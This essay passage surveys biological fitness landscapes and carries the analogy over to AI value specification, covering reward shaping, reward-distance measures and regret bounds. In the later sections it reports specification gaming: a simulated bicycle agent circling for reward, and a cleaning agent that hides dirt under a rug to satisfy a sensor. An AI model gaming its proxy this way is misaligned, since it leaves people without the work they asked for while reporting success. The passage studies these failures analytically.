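| Kind of interaction | f(00) | f(10) | f(01) | f(11) | e | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (additive) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Magnitude epistasis | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 | −4 | 11 |
| Sign epistasis | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | −4 | 01 |
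| Reciprocal sign epistasis | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 10 and 01 |

With magnitude epistasis, each mutation in this example raises fitness by 5 on its own but by only 1 if the other is already present. Both still help, so a population can acquire them by selection in either order. With sign epistasis, a mutation at the first site raises fitness by 2 on its own but lowers it by 2 once the second site has mutated. With reciprocal sign epistasis, this reversal happens at both sites. Each mutation raises fitness by 3 on its own but lowers it by 1 if the other is present, so a population that has acquired either one stops there.

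All three examples have the same e, which means that the amount of epistasis doesn't tell you whether a population can get stuck. What matters is whether the effects change sign. As Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, explain, a landscape without neutral mutations needs at least n − 1 cases of reciprocal sign epistasis to have n peaks. (If some mutations have no effect at all, the reversal may show up only when several mutations count as a single step.)

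Reciprocal sign epistasis doesn't prove that a landscape has more than one peak. A population stuck at 10 in the table might have a way out through a mutation at a third site. With enough sites, a landscape can have a single peak even when almost every pair of sites shows reciprocal sign epistasis against almost every genetic background.

### A model with adjustable ruggedness

For most of the twentieth century, biologists had no measured landscapes to study and worked with mathematical ones. The best known is Stuart Kauffman's *NK model*. A genotype has N sites, each in state 0 or 1, and every site makes a contribution that depends on its own state and on the states of K other sites:

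fitness = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ(state of site i, states of its K partners)

For each site, the model fills a table with random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each combination of states. The table has two entries if K = 0, eight if K = 2 and 1,024 if K = 9.

At K = 0, each site has a better state and a worse one, regardless of the states of the other sites. The landscape therefore has one peak, and a population can reach it by improving the sites in any order. At a random starting point, about half the sites are already in their better state, so the climb takes about N/2 steps.

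At the other extreme, K = N − 1, every site depends on every other. A single mutation changes which entry applies in every table, so the new fitness has nothing to do with the old one. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, derive the number of peaks on a random landscape like this. A genotype has N neighbors and is a peak if it has the highest of N + 1 random values, which happens with probability 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N genotypes, so

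expected number of peaks = 2^N / (N + 1)

For N = 10, the expected number of peaks is 1,024/11, or about 93, and their formula for the variance implies a standard deviation of about 6. For N = 20, the expected number is nearly 50,000. Pahujani and Krug point out that this largely resolves the dispute between Wright and Fisher. Peaks are rare, as Fisher argued, since fewer than 5 percent of genotypes are peaks when N = 20, but there are so many genotypes that peaks are also extremely numerous, as Wright feared.

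Between the extremes, ruggedness increases with K. It can be measured by the correlation between the fitness of neighbors. A mutation redraws K + 1 of the N contributions on average and leaves the rest unchanged, so the correlation over many landscapes drawn this way is 1 − (K + 1)/N, as Verel, Collard and Clergue (2007) report in *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* With N = 10, the correlation falls from 0.9 at K = 0 to 0.5 at K = 4 and 0 at K = 9.

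Like other comparisons of neighbors, this measure depends on both roughness and steepness, so it is below 1 even when there is no epistasis. Ferretti and colleagues instead use γ, the correlation between a mutation's effect in one genotype and its effect in a neighboring genotype. γ equals 1 whenever mutations act independently, however steep the slope is. In the NK model it is roughly 1 − K/(N − 1), so it is 1 for an additive landscape (K = 0) and about 0 for a random one (K = N − 1).

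When a landscape has many peaks, a climber can get stuck below the highest one. On a landscape with N = 20 and K = 15, Verel and colleagues ran a climber that always moves to the best neighbor. It typically stalled at a fitness of about 0.67, compared with about 0.5 for random genotypes and 0.79 for the best genotype.

Some ruggedness can help, though. In *Effects of Epistasis and Pleiotropy on Fitness Landscapes*, Østman (2013) simulated 5,000 organisms with 20 sites each. Their final fitness rose with K until K was about 5, and then declined. The highest peaks in this model get higher as K grows. A population with enough mutations can cross a shallow valley because some of its less fit members survive long enough to mutate again.

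### Flat ground

Two genotypes in the NK model almost never have exactly the same fitness, because each gene's contribution to fitness is a random decimal. Different versions of a real gene can have the same fitness, because selection acts on what the gene produces, and many sequences can produce the same thing.

The classic case is RNA, a chain of four bases (A, C, G and U) that folds back on itself where bases pair up. G pairs with C, A with U, and, more weakly, G with U. In 1994 Peter Schuster and colleagues studied which sequences fold into which structures. They found that many sequences fold into each common structure, and that these sequences form connected *neutral networks* that extend through the space of possible sequences. A population can move along such a network one mutation at a time while the structure stays the same.

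For example, a short hairpin might have a stem of eight pairs and a loop of four unpaired bases, 20 bases in total. Each pair can take six forms, counting G–C and C–G separately, and each loop base can be any of the four. So 6^8 × 4^4, or about 430 million, of the 1.1 trillion sequences of that length could form the hairpin. Fewer actually do, because some would fold more readily into another shape.

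Now suppose the stem consists entirely of G–C pairs. One mutation turns a G–C pair into G–U, and a second turns G–U into A–U. The two bases stay paired after each mutation. If we repeat this along the stem and also change the loop, we get a sequence that differs from the original at all 20 positions but can still form the same hairpin.

The network isn't always in one piece, because G–C cannot become C–G one base at a time without breaking the pair. If no pair may break, the 430 million sequences separate into 256 networks of about 1.7 million each. Srivastava and colleagues call these connected pieces *neutral components*. They also describe how drifting along a component can change which structures are one mutation away, even though the sequence's own structure stays the same. A mutation that is harmless to one sequence can therefore be fatal to another that works equally well.

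Viable genotypes can form a large connected network even when most mutations are fatal. *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes* (Szendro, Schenk and colleagues, 2012) describes a model in which each genotype is viable with probability p and dead otherwise, regardless of its neighbors. Mathematicians have shown that a giant connected network of viable genotypes appears once p exceeds roughly 1/N, where N is the number of sites. With 1,000 sites and p = 0.002, about 998 of a typical genotype's 1,000 possible mutations are fatal, but a population can still move across much of the space through the viable ones.

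### Glowing proteins and the edge of a cliff

Sarkisyan, Bolotin and colleagues (2016), in *Local fitness landscape of the green fluorescent protein*, measured the brightness of 51,715 versions of avGFP, a jellyfish protein that glows green. They introduced random mutations into its gene, used a machine to sort the cells by brightness, and sequenced the genes in each group. Experiments on this scale became practical when sequencing became cheap.

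At least three quarters of the single mutations dimmed the protein, many of them only slightly, and about 9 percent cut its brightness more than fivefold. Among versions with several mutations, up to 30 percent, depending on the number of mutations, were at least five times dimmer than they would have been if the mutations had acted independently. Most versions with five or more mutations didn't glow at all.

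The team could explain nearly all of this with a simple rule:

log brightness = S(p), where p = the sum of the mutations' separate effects

S is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the top and bottom with a sharp drop between them. A straight line in place of S explained 70 percent of the variation in the data, a basic S-curve 85 percent, and a more flexible version 93.5 percent. The curve probably has this shape because the protein has a margin of stability, and it stays folded and bright until mutations use up that margin.

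The team estimated that brightness drops sharply once a protein has lost about 7 to 9 kilocalories per mole of stability. Suppose each of four mutations lowers stability by 2.5. The protein stays bright with any one of them, but all four together lower stability by 10, and it goes dark. A version with three of them has hardly any margin left but may still glow almost as brightly as the original, so measuring its brightness would not reveal how close it is to failing.

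The width of the safe region varies widely, even among closely related proteins. In *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design*, Gonzalez Somermeyer, Fleiss and colleagues (2022) measured three more green fluorescent proteins and compared them with avGFP.

| Protein | Mutations at which half the versions stop working | Versions at least twofold brighter or dimmer than independent effects predict |
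|---|---|---|
| cgreGFP | 3.2 | 14.4% |
| avGFP | 4.1 | 21.4% |
| amacGFP | 5.8 | 5.3% |
| ppluGFP2 | 6.2 | 6.8% |

avGFP and amacGFP come from jellyfish of the same genus and their sequences are 82 percent identical, but avGFP has a sharp fitness peak and amacGFP has a much flatter one. Stability explains only part of the variation in robustness among the four proteins studied. The least stable protein was the most fragile and the most stable was the most robust, but avGFP is fragile despite being more stable than amacGFP. Neither a protein's function nor the robustness of its closest relative in the study would have been enough to predict how robust it was.

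### Many peaks, but easy to climb

The fluorescent protein experiments cover a wide area thinly, while Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, covered a small area almost completely. They chose nine neighboring DNA letters in *folA*, a gene that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to make an essential enzyme, and created all 4^9 = 262,144 versions. They grew the bacteria in trimethoprim, an antibiotic that blocks the enzyme, and measured which versions multiplied, obtaining results for 99.7 percent of the versions.

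About 93 percent of the versions produced no working enzyme. The nine letters encode three amino acids, and nearly all the working versions had one of two similar amino acids, aspartate or glutamate, at the same one of those three positions. Whether the enzyme worked therefore depended mostly on that position, although the amino acid there also affected which ones worked at the other two.

The team analyzed the largest connected part of the landscape, which contains 135,178 versions, and found 514 peaks. About 18,000 of these versions work, and most of those have 27 neighbors. If their fitness values were random, about 1 in 28 would be a peak, or roughly 640 in total, which is close to the number found. Of the 514 peaks, 408 were less fit than the original gene, and only 74 were high, with antibiotic resistance at least a hundred times that of the original.

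The team simulated a million populations that started at random points and moved uphill one mutation at a time, and 76.5 percent reached a high peak. In a more realistic simulation, with competing mutants and occasional steps downhill, 73.1 percent did. Wright would have expected most populations to end up on one of the low peaks.

Populations can reach high peaks from a much larger part of the landscape than low peaks. A typical low peak can be reached by uphill steps from only 28 versions, but a typical high peak can be reached from 69 percent of the landscape. If a high peak is two mutations away, 86 percent of the shortest routes go uphill all the way. At nine mutations this falls to 1 percent, but nine mutations can occur in 362,880 orders, so even 1 percent can mean thousands of usable routes.

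Chance still determines which high peak a population reaches. When the team started 1,000 populations from the same version, the populations ended up on about 30 different high peaks on average. A population's final fitness was fairly predictable even though its final genes were not.

The simulations behind the 76.5 percent figure left out nearly half of all possible versions, mostly broken ones with no working neighbors. Selection can't improve these broken versions because no single mutation makes them work. The landscape is therefore easy to navigate only for a population that already has a working enzyme or is one mutation away from having one.

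### Comparing landscapes

Other landscapes are harder to climb. In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (2016), Wu, Dai and colleagues studied four positions in a protein called GB1, with 160,000 possible combinations of amino acids. They reported that adaptation was easier with detours, in which a population may gain a mutation and later lose it. Detours hardly matter in *folA*, where the shortest uphill route to a high peak is on average less than one mutation longer than the most direct route.

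Pahujani and Krug describe a more extreme case, a study of 15 mutations in the spike protein that separate the original Wuhan strain of the coronavirus from the Omicron BA.1 variant. The mutations could have occurred in 1.3 trillion orders, but no order strengthened the protein's binding to human cells at every step. The study's explanation for how Omicron still evolved is that it spread by evading human immunity, so binding strength was a poor measure of fitness. A landscape can therefore look impassable because researchers measured a trait that doesn't track fitness well.

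Individual studies differ too much in method to show what is typical, and recent work has begun to compare them systematically. In *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, Huang, Zhou and Li (2025) collected 155 landscapes from 61 earlier works, with 2.2 million sequences in total. Each landscape came from an attempt to measure every combination of a chosen set of mutations. Their software, GraphFLA, computes the same 20 measures of ruggedness, epistasis, neutrality and ease of navigation for each landscape.

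They also applied it to more than 5,000 other landscapes to test when machine-learning models can predict the effects of mutations. Prediction was harder on landscapes that were more rugged, had more epistasis or more flat ground, or were harder to navigate. But Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues found that models designed new fluorescent proteins more accurately when they started from a fragile protein. The two results may be compatible, because the effects of mutations on a fragile protein are harder to predict, but many of its mutants fail, and a model can use those failures to learn where the safe region ends.

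Srivastava and colleagues conclude from the theoretical work that common measures, such as the number of peaks, are generally a poor guide to whether populations reach high fitness. They propose a new measure, *navigational ruggedness*, which depends on where evolving populations end up. The *folA* results support their conclusion, since anyone judging by the 514 peaks would have wrongly expected most populations to get stuck at low fitness.

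The same fitness landscape can have many harmless mutations, a few severely damaging ones and many peaks. About a quarter of the single mutations in avGFP made no measurable difference, and about one in eleven was severe. In *folA*, 11 percent of neighboring versions had fitness values too close for the team to tell apart reliably, even though the landscape had hundreds of peaks and one position where most changes destroyed the enzyme. Whether a gene is robust or fragile therefore depends on which changes it undergoes, how many, and from what starting point.

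### What the samples leave out

Biologists have measured only a tiny fraction of any large landscape. Sarkisyan and colleagues tested 90 percent of the amino acid changes that a single-letter mutation can produce in avGFP, but only 2 percent of the pairs and about one in 3 billion of the combinations of five. Of the 217 protein datasets that Huang, Zhou and Li took from ProteinGym, a standard collection, 168 contain only single mutants. Such datasets show how sharply fitness changes one mutation away from a working gene, but not how the effects of mutations combine.

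Gaps in the data can also make a landscape look harder to climb than it is. When Huang, Zhou and Li deleted half the genotypes from simulated NK landscapes, their score for the highest peak's accessibility fell from 0.67 to 0.32, because many uphill routes had lost a step. The measured frequency of reciprocal sign epistasis barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.18. Sparse data may therefore be enough to estimate how often mutations conflict, but not to tell whether a population could reach the highest peak despite those conflicts.

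Measured ruggedness also depends on which mutations researchers choose. Szendro and colleagues compared the complete landscapes available in 2012, most of them very small, and found less ruggedness where researchers had picked mutations already known to work well together. Studies of how a successful gene evolved tend to use such mutations, so their landscapes are probably smoother than average.

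Nearly all of these experiments start from a gene that evolution has already refined, which biases the results in two opposite ways. *How far can you go?*, a review of protein landscapes, notes that a natural protein has presumably evolved to a local peak, so most first mutations should be expected to make it worse. A mediocre starting point would leave more room for improvement. But evolution may also have favored sequences that tolerate mutations. Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues found that most of the bright single mutants of their proteins were more fragile than the natural versions, so a typical working sequence may tolerate mutations less well than the ones biologists usually study.

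Biologists have very little data on protein sequences far from any natural gene. Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than one in 100 billion possible sequences may work at all, so random sampling would find almost nothing. *Experimental Rugged Fitness Landscape in Protein Sequence Space*, by Hayashi, Aita and colleagues (2006), describes one of the few experiments that started from a random sequence. They took a protein that a virus needs to infect bacteria, replaced part of it with a random chain of 139 amino acids, and put the virus through 20 rounds of mutation and selection. The virus's ability to infect bacteria rose about 17,000-fold, so selection could find improvements even from a starting point that evolution had never shaped.

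## Applying the landscape picture to values

To apply the biologists' picture to values, we can give each part of a fitness landscape a counterpart:

| Fitness landscape | Landscape of values |
|---|---|
| Genotype | Value specification |
| Mutation | An edit to the specification, or an error in learning it |
| The organism's environment | The system that optimizes the specification, and the world it acts in |
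| Fitness | The true reward of the outcome after optimization |
| Neutral mutation | A change that leaves the best policy the same |
| Epistasis | Errors whose joint cost differs from the sum of their separate costs |

The landscape picture is an analogy, and nobody has measured such a landscape for human values. A sorting machine can measure how brightly a protein glows, but no instrument measures the true reward. A full measurement would also require running a strong optimizer on thousands of slightly wrong specifications, which would be reckless if some of the errors are ruinous. The essay *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives only a rough guess that, of the specifications that might end up in an AI system, a "non-trivial fraction" would lead to catastrophe under plausible optimization and another non-trivial fraction would turn out well.

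Some parts of the analogy are exact, though, because researchers have worked out which changes to a reward function are neutral and how to measure the distance between two reward functions.

### Changes that make no difference

In reinforcement learning theory, a task is a series of steps. At each step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, but a reward t steps away counts γ^t as much as an immediate one. The *discount factor* γ is usually a little below 1.

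Doubling every reward doubles every policy's total, so the best policy stays the best. If the task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is also harmless, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to every total. If the task can end, the same change may be disastrous. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a job, after which all rewards stop, and γ is 0.99. If the designer adds 0.1 points to every step, an agent that never finishes collects 10 points, so the best policy is to leave the job undone.

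Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious neutral change, which researchers call *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted gain in potential to each reward:

new R(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole course of events, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts it, and so on. The agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added reward can change the best policy in some environment.

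Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a well-known failure of this kind. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for riding toward a goal, but didn't penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles, because part of every lap headed toward the goal. If the reward had been based on a potential that rises near the goal, the agent would have lost as much by riding away as it gained by riding toward it.

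Two reward functions may also agree in one environment and disagree in another. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the agent chooses it, as the user wants. If A becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C, the user's least preferred option.

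Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose a button opens one of two rooms with equal probability, and both rooms are worth 1. A specification that values the rooms at 9 and −7 has the same average, so the agent presses the button as often as it should. In a building where the button always opens the second room, the same agent would avoid pressing it. They proved that for any true reward and any two environments, the reward can be changed so that each action's average reward stays the same in the first environment but takes any chosen value in the second, wherever the action's consequences differ between the two. The theorem shows what training data can fail to rule out, but not how often real training produces such a specification.

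The same work lists what different kinds of data can reveal about a reward function. Unlimited comparisons between short stretches of behavior would determine the reward of every step that can occur in the training environment, if people's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Perfect judges would reveal less, because their choices show only which option is better, while the error rate of imperfect judges also shows by how much. Real people's mistakes don't follow this formula exactly, so the result is a best case.

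### Distances that ignore neutral changes

Comparing two reward functions number by number, like comparing two genes letter by letter, reveals little about how differently they work. Multiplying a reward function by a million changes its numbers enormously, but the same behavior remains optimal. Flipping the sign of every reward reverses the ranking of behaviors, but it barely changes the numbers if the rewards are all tiny.

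Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to avoid this problem. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all functions that differ only by potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen sample of steps:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. On a grid of nine squares, the team compared two rewards that favor the same route if every move succeeds. One of them includes a cliff with a penalty of 4, so under that reward a detour is worthwhile if the agent can slip. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

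The team also proved that the regret from optimizing the wrong reward is at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

Halving the distance halves this limit on the loss, so the limit shrinks smoothly as the specification improves. But K must be large enough that, under either reward's best policy, no step is more than K times as common as it is in the sample. If optimization favors steps that are very rare in the sample, K is enormous and the limit is too high to be useful.

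Gleave and colleagues showed this in a simulated maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They built a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, which it rewards more than the goal. They measured its distance from the true reward with three samples of steps, then trained agents on it and on two learned rewards.

| Reward used in training | Distance, random behavior | Distance, expert behavior | Distance, mixture of both | True return |
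|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

When judged by expert behavior, Mirage looks about 2,000 times closer to the true reward than the reward learned from preferences does, but training on it gives the worst result in the table. Mixing expert and random moves exposes the flaw because the expert moves take the agent around the wall and the random ones then take it away from the goal. The team knew where the mirage was because they had put it there, but someone checking a real specification wouldn't know which unusual places to include.

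EPIC has a second weakness. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proved that it does not limit regret as a share of what is achievable in a given environment. Their own family of distances, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), also ignores changes like the one to the two rooms' values, which leave each action's average reward the same. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. For any given environment, there are also two positive constants, L and U, such that

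L × distance ≤ worst-case regret / (best achievable − worst achievable) ≤ U × distance

Regret here is the true reward lost by switching from one policy to another that scores at least as high on the proxy. Any other distance with both properties is within constant factors of STARC.

By this measure, small errors do cause only small losses. This is limited reassurance, because STARC counts a specification as distant whenever optimizing it could do great harm. A developer would have to know the true reward to calculate the distance, and the theorem does not guarantee that U is small. Estimating the distance from samples is also difficult. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and its shaped copy, although the true distance is 0. Their estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71, so the estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but their sizes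 were badly off.

They also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated worlds with 32 states and four actions, which may be the closest anyone has come to surveying a value landscape. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 when distance was measured with EPIC and 0.86 with a comparable version of STARC. But results from random rewards in such small worlds are weak evidence about values that nearly match human ones.

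### Do the parts of value add or multiply?

Epistasis concerns how errors combine. Suppose the value of an outcome depends on five components, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored from 0 to 1. The total could be their average, their product, or their geometric mean (the fifth root of the product). Østman used a geometric mean in his version of the NK model because it allows for lethal mutations, which reduce one component to zero and so make the organism's fitness zero.

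| What goes wrong | Average | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component falls to zero | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Every component falls by 10% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| One component falls by 90% | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

Yudkowsky's examples of a future without novelty or without consciousness rely on combining values with something like the product or the geometric mean. Someone who thinks endless bliss without novelty would still be wonderful is closer to averaging them.

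Raising one component never lowers the product, so multiplication leaves the landscape with a single peak rather than making it rugged. On a logarithmic scale, there is no epistasis. But the loss from each error depends on the other components. If one component drops from 1 to 0.9, the product falls by 0.1 when the other four are perfect, but only by about 0.006 when each of them is at one half. A developer who starts with a very poor specification might therefore correct one serious mistake after another and see almost no improvement until the last few.

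Small misjudgments also reduce the product less than the table suggests. Suppose an AI divides a fixed budget between the five components and the true value is the product of their shares. The best split is 20 percent each. If the AI slightly undervalues one component, giving it 18 percent and the others 20.5 percent each, the result is still 99 percent as good as the best. If it leaves that component out and gives the others 25 percent each, the value is zero. This fits Grace's distinction between a face that is slightly off and a face without nostrils.

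### An argument that value multiplies

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that the value of the future may well behave like a product of factors. It sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future, defined as one better than 99.99 percent of the possibilities, at 1. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

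The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people who live in peace on a restored Earth, with hardly any animal suffering. Even this future could have lost most of its potential value if its inhabitants owned and mistreated digital minds, had the wrong view of what makes a life go well, or settled only one solar system when they could have filled galaxies. These mistakes might not bother the inhabitants. The authors point out that people in past societies often failed to notice that slavery or the subjugation of women was wrong. They also compare this future to a life that goes well in every way except for chronic pain. Such a life may be closer in value to an average life than to the best ones.

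Their toy model scores each future by multiplying five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future scores 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034. The best feasible future, which they take here as the top one in a thousand, scores 0.48. The average future is about 6 percent as good as the best feasible one, and about 1.5 percent of futures are at least half as good. Averaging the five factors instead would make the average future about 58 percent as good as the best feasible one.

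A factor drawn in this way averages 0.5, so a typical future in the model gets every component badly wrong. These numbers are therefore not evidence that small errors are ruinous. If the errors were small, with each factor between 0.9 and 1, the average product would be 0.77.

The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 can't represent a future worse than extinction, such as one that spreads suffering across the universe. Allowing negative factors would not easily fix this, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number.

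The number of factors matters too, and nobody knows how to count them. With 100 factors instead of five, the average score would be about 10^−30. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) summarizes the essay on a forum (finm is Moorhouse's username). There, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that if value is this fragile, most factors will still be wrong after any intervention. A tenfold improvement might only raise the future from 10^−10 to 10^−9 of the best possible. MacAskill agreed for 100 factors but thought that five might be manageable.

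Moorhouse added that the average product is much higher if the factors rise and fall together. If all five always had the same score, it would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, even though each factor's own average would be unchanged. This could matter for AI, because a system that learns its values from human writing learns every component from the same source, and so might well get most of them roughly right or most of them wrong.

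The essay's other argument does not depend on multiplication. On many moral views, value adds up across space and time, so a flaw in one galaxy does not reduce the value of the others. But an error that the AI repeats in every galaxy can still lose most of the possible value. If the best use of matter is a hundred times as valuable as a typical good use, an AI that fills every galaxy with the typical use achieves only 1 percent of what was possible.

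Views that cap value can be even more demanding. Suppose good things and bad things have separate but equal limits, and a common-sense utopia around one star reaches half the limit for good. By symmetry, one star system's worth of bad things reaches half the limit for bad. A civilization around 10^22 stars would then fall below half the possible value if it used a single star's worth of resources for bad ends. Forethought finds one kind of view that is easygoing, which adds all good and bad together and puts a low cap on the difference that humanity makes. Forethought considers this view implausible, partly because a tiny shift in the balance of good and bad could move a future from no better than extinction to nearly ideal.

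All of this depends on trusting the theories over a strong intuition. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they would instinctively choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10 percent chance of the best possible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. They conclude that this intuition is wrong, but a reader could just as reasonably reject the product model instead. No measurement could settle which is wrong.

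### Where the analogy breaks down

Evolution can reach a high peak only through a chain of working ancestors, but a designer can aim for it directly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them. However, it is much harder to tell whether a specification of values is right than whether an aircraft flies.

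Training a reward model is also a search, but it seeks agreement with human judgments rather than a better final outcome, so local peaks in the value landscape can't trap it. Developers could still get stuck on one if they release a system, see how it behaves and adjust its specification a little at a time. When a specification is already close to the right one, the main concern is how sharply value falls with small errors.

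The number of peaks doesn't show how much a small error would lose. A landscape with a thousand peaks and valleys, all between 0.98 and 1, would be very rugged, but no error could lose more than 0.02. The product of five components has only one peak, but its sides are steep. Østman makes a similar distinction in biology, where he says epistasis creates the peaks, while the range of fitness depends on *pleiotropy*, in which one mutation affects several traits. The NK model links epistasis and pleiotropy, but in nature they can vary separately. The hundreds of peaks in *folA* are therefore no evidence that human values are fragile. A closer parallel to the danger would be a pleiotropic error, such as a mistake about which beings count morally, which would distort happiness, freedom and fairness at once.

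Learning errors also differ from the random mutations that biologists introduce. For example, a reward model that favors confident answers makes the same kind of mistake on thousands of questions. Developers find and correct many of the errors that appear in ordinary use, so the remaining ones tend to be in situations nobody has checked. A survey of random edits could overstate the danger, because training removes many harmful errors, or understate it, because the errors that remain are hard to detect.

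The most serious difference between a mutated protein and an AI with flawed values is that the AI searches for top-scoring outcomes. It therefore tends to find whatever its specification overrates, and the damage grows with the strength of the search. Heat and water act on a protein without searching for its weak points. Parasites are a better comparison, because they evolve to exploit weaknesses in their hosts. We therefore can't use the share of mutations that stop a jellyfish protein from glowing to estimate what share of errors in values would be fatal under strong optimization.

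A policy that fails at the intended task may score as well on a proxy as one that does it properly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives an example from a simulated room of 25 squares, four of them dirty. A robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and the proxy was a sensor that counted the squares that didn't look dirty. Averaged over 20 layouts, a hand-written honest policy scored 23.9 on the sensor and properly disposed of 3.6 pieces of dirt. A policy that hid everything scored 24.0 and disposed of none.

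Osei then trained an agent on the sensor's reward, with potential-based shaping to speed up learning. It scored 23 but disposed of no dirt, probably because hiding dirt takes one action while disposing of it takes several. A second agent, which learned partly from honest demonstrations and was penalized for hiding dirt or failing to deliver it, also scored 23 on the sensor but disposed of two pieces.

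## Theorems on when a small reward error does little harm

The sensor in Osei's cleaning room made one large mistake by counting dirt under a rug as gone. A proxy might instead be slightly wrong about many things but never far wrong about anything. A proof of only a few lines shows that an agent optimizing such a proxy can lose only a limited amount of true reward, however hard it optimizes.

### A limit on the loss

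Assume that the proxy reward is within ε of the true reward in every situation. With a discount factor of γ, the proxy total and the true total of any policy differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

Let T be the truly best policy and P the policy that scores best on the proxy. Then:

1. The true total of P is at least its proxy total minus ε/(1 − γ).
2. The proxy total of P is at least the proxy total of T, because no policy beats P on the proxy.
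3. The proxy total of T is at least its true total minus ε/(1 − γ).

P's true total is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below T's, so the regret can't exceed that amount.

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, discounted totals run from 0 to 100. If a proxy is never off by more than 0.01 per step, its total for any policy is off by at most 1, and a policy that is optimal under the proxy falls at most 2 short of the best true total. The loss can reach 2. Suppose one job has a true reward of 0.51 per step and another 0.49, and the proxy gives both 0.50. The agent may then do the worse job forever, losing 0.02 per step, for a discounted total of 2.

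The proof holds however the environment works, but it assumes that the agent finds the proxy's best policy. If the agent falls short of that policy by δ on the proxy, the limit rises to 2ε/(1 − γ) + δ. Stronger optimization reduces δ and so improves the guarantee, which is the opposite of what happens in overoptimization.

In July 2018, Eric Langlois applied this reasoning to the debate about fragile values in a post called *Bounding Goodhart's Law*. Langlois concluded that a slightly wrong reward function makes the result only slightly worse, rather than arbitrarily bad, if "slightly wrong" means that the worst-case error is small.

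Langlois also showed that the proxy doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as it doesn't greatly underrate what the truly best policy does or greatly overrate what the proxy's own best policy does. Suppose an agent chooses a position on a line, and only position 1 has any value. A proxy that rewards position 0.999 instead is useless, even though the two positions are almost the same. Another proxy gives 0.999 points for position 1, 0.001 for position 0.999 and −10 for position 2. Its error of 10 at position 2 does no harm, because position 2 isn't the best choice under either the proxy or the true reward. Langlois concluded that valuing the wrong things is far more dangerous than slightly misjudging the value of the right ones.

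The proof also works if T is any other policy, such as what a human would do. If the agent in the example above can leave the world alone, its result is at most 2 points worse than if it had done so. On Marklund and colleagues' scale, if the baseline value is 50 points above the orthogonal value, a 2-point loss from the baseline corresponds to an η of only 0.04.

A large ε doesn't prove that a proxy is dangerous, though, because rescaling or potential-based shaping can make ε very large without changing the best policy.

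### Behavior can jump when options tie

A small change in the reward can completely change an agent's behavior while barely changing its results. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, shows that if no reward changes by more than ε, the value of each action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterward, changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If every state has a single best action, and this stays true for all nearby rewards, the best policy also changes continuously. If the agent also has a finite list of actions, a small enough change in the reward does not change what it does.

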